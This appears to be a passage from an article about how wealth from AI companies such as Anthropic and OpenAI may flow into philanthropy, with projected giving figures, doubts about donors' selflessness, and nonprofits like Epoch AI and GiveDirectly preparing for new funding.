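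Berger is hopeful about what the money could do. He told Smith that AI wealth might add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who assumed that donors connected to Anthropic and OpenAI would spend a tenth of $370 billion each year. The philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that the new wealth was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty.

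The philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) doubts that the donors will be so selfless, arguing in *Effective Altruism's big payday* that utilitarians can easily persuade themselves that self-serving choices are good for everyone. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects AI donors to feel unusual urgency, but told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Breaking such public pledges would embarrass the founders, but no charity could make them pay.

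Nonprofits are already preparing to grow. Coefficient Giving is making larger grants partly to give organizations time to hire and plan before new donors arrive. Its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, a research group that is roughly tripling its capacity. Unlike the Effective Ventures projects that spent money FTX had promised but never paid, these groups can plan around commitments from an established funder. But if the expected donors have not appeared when the grants run out, a research group that has tripled in size will have to lay people off. GiveDirectly has taken less risk by arranging a supply of mobile phones, at about $15 each, for people who need one to receive cash transfers, because it can order fewer phones if the new donations don't come.
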